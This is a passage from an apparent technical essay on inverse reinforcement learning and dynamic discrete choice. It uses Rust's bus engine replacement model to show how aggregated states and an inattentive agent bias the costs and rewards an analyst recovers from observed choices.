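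The gauge is a simple signal of this kind. When it shows green, Bayes' rule gives each of the two mileages a probability equal to its share of green months. These are exactly the averaging weights of the merged model, which now describe Zurcher's beliefs. (He would also have to forget whether he replaced the engine last month, since otherwise he would know it was new.)

If Zurcher planned this way with θ₁ = 1, R = 2 and equal weights, the two-cluster model would recover both parameters exactly from a long record. The full model would give θ₁ = 0.82 and R = 1.93, because it assumes that Zurcher could distinguish mileages that looked the same to him.

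A long record can reveal a manager who uses only the gauge, because his replacement rates are equal at mileages 0 and 1. A manager who reads the exact mileage but simplifies when planning ahead is harder to detect. Suppose he knows this month's running cost and next month's cluster exactly, but values each cluster as the merged model does. He would replace 12, 40, 64 and 83 per cent of engines at mileages 0 to 3, while a manager who planned with all four mileages would replace 17, 42, 69 and 86 per cent. Different choices within a cluster therefore show that the agent distinguishes between the states, but not that it uses the distinction when planning.

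Hoiles and colleagues studied real people making simpler decisions. They divided YouTube viewers into groups of about 3,500 and tested whether any combination of reward and cost of attention could explain how each group commented on popular and unpopular videos. They found that one could for most groups, so the comments are compatible with inattention. But because their model treats each decision separately, the result provides little evidence about how people simplify a plan that runs over many months.

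Inattention also doesn't justify keeping the clusters fixed when the environment changes. In the model of Hoiles and colleagues, the agent chooses its signal by weighing the benefit of better decisions against the attention the signal requires. If engines became much more expensive, Zurcher might start reading the exact mileage, and the old clusters would no longer describe what he knew. His beliefs about the mileages in the green zone should also change when the mix of buses changes.

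### The wrong model of the agent

An analyst uses the model of the agent twice, first to infer θ from past choices and then to predict new ones. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) makes this point about the assumed distribution of the shocks in a model like Rust's. The analyst also uses the aggregated states in both steps. In the two-cluster bus model, the error in θ offsets the error in the states, but it no longer does so if the environment changes or the analyst returns to the original states.

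Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for agents that are not quite optimal, but their guarantees then include an extra error term. A manager who plans with a gauge is such an agent if the analyst fits the full model to his choices. Collecting more of his choices would not remove the error, because he would keep choosing in the same way. A small loss to the manager also does not guarantee a small error in the recovered reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound on the squared distance between the true and recovered rewards, after allowing for shaping, divides the agent's loss by a constant that can be extremely small when the agent is patient.
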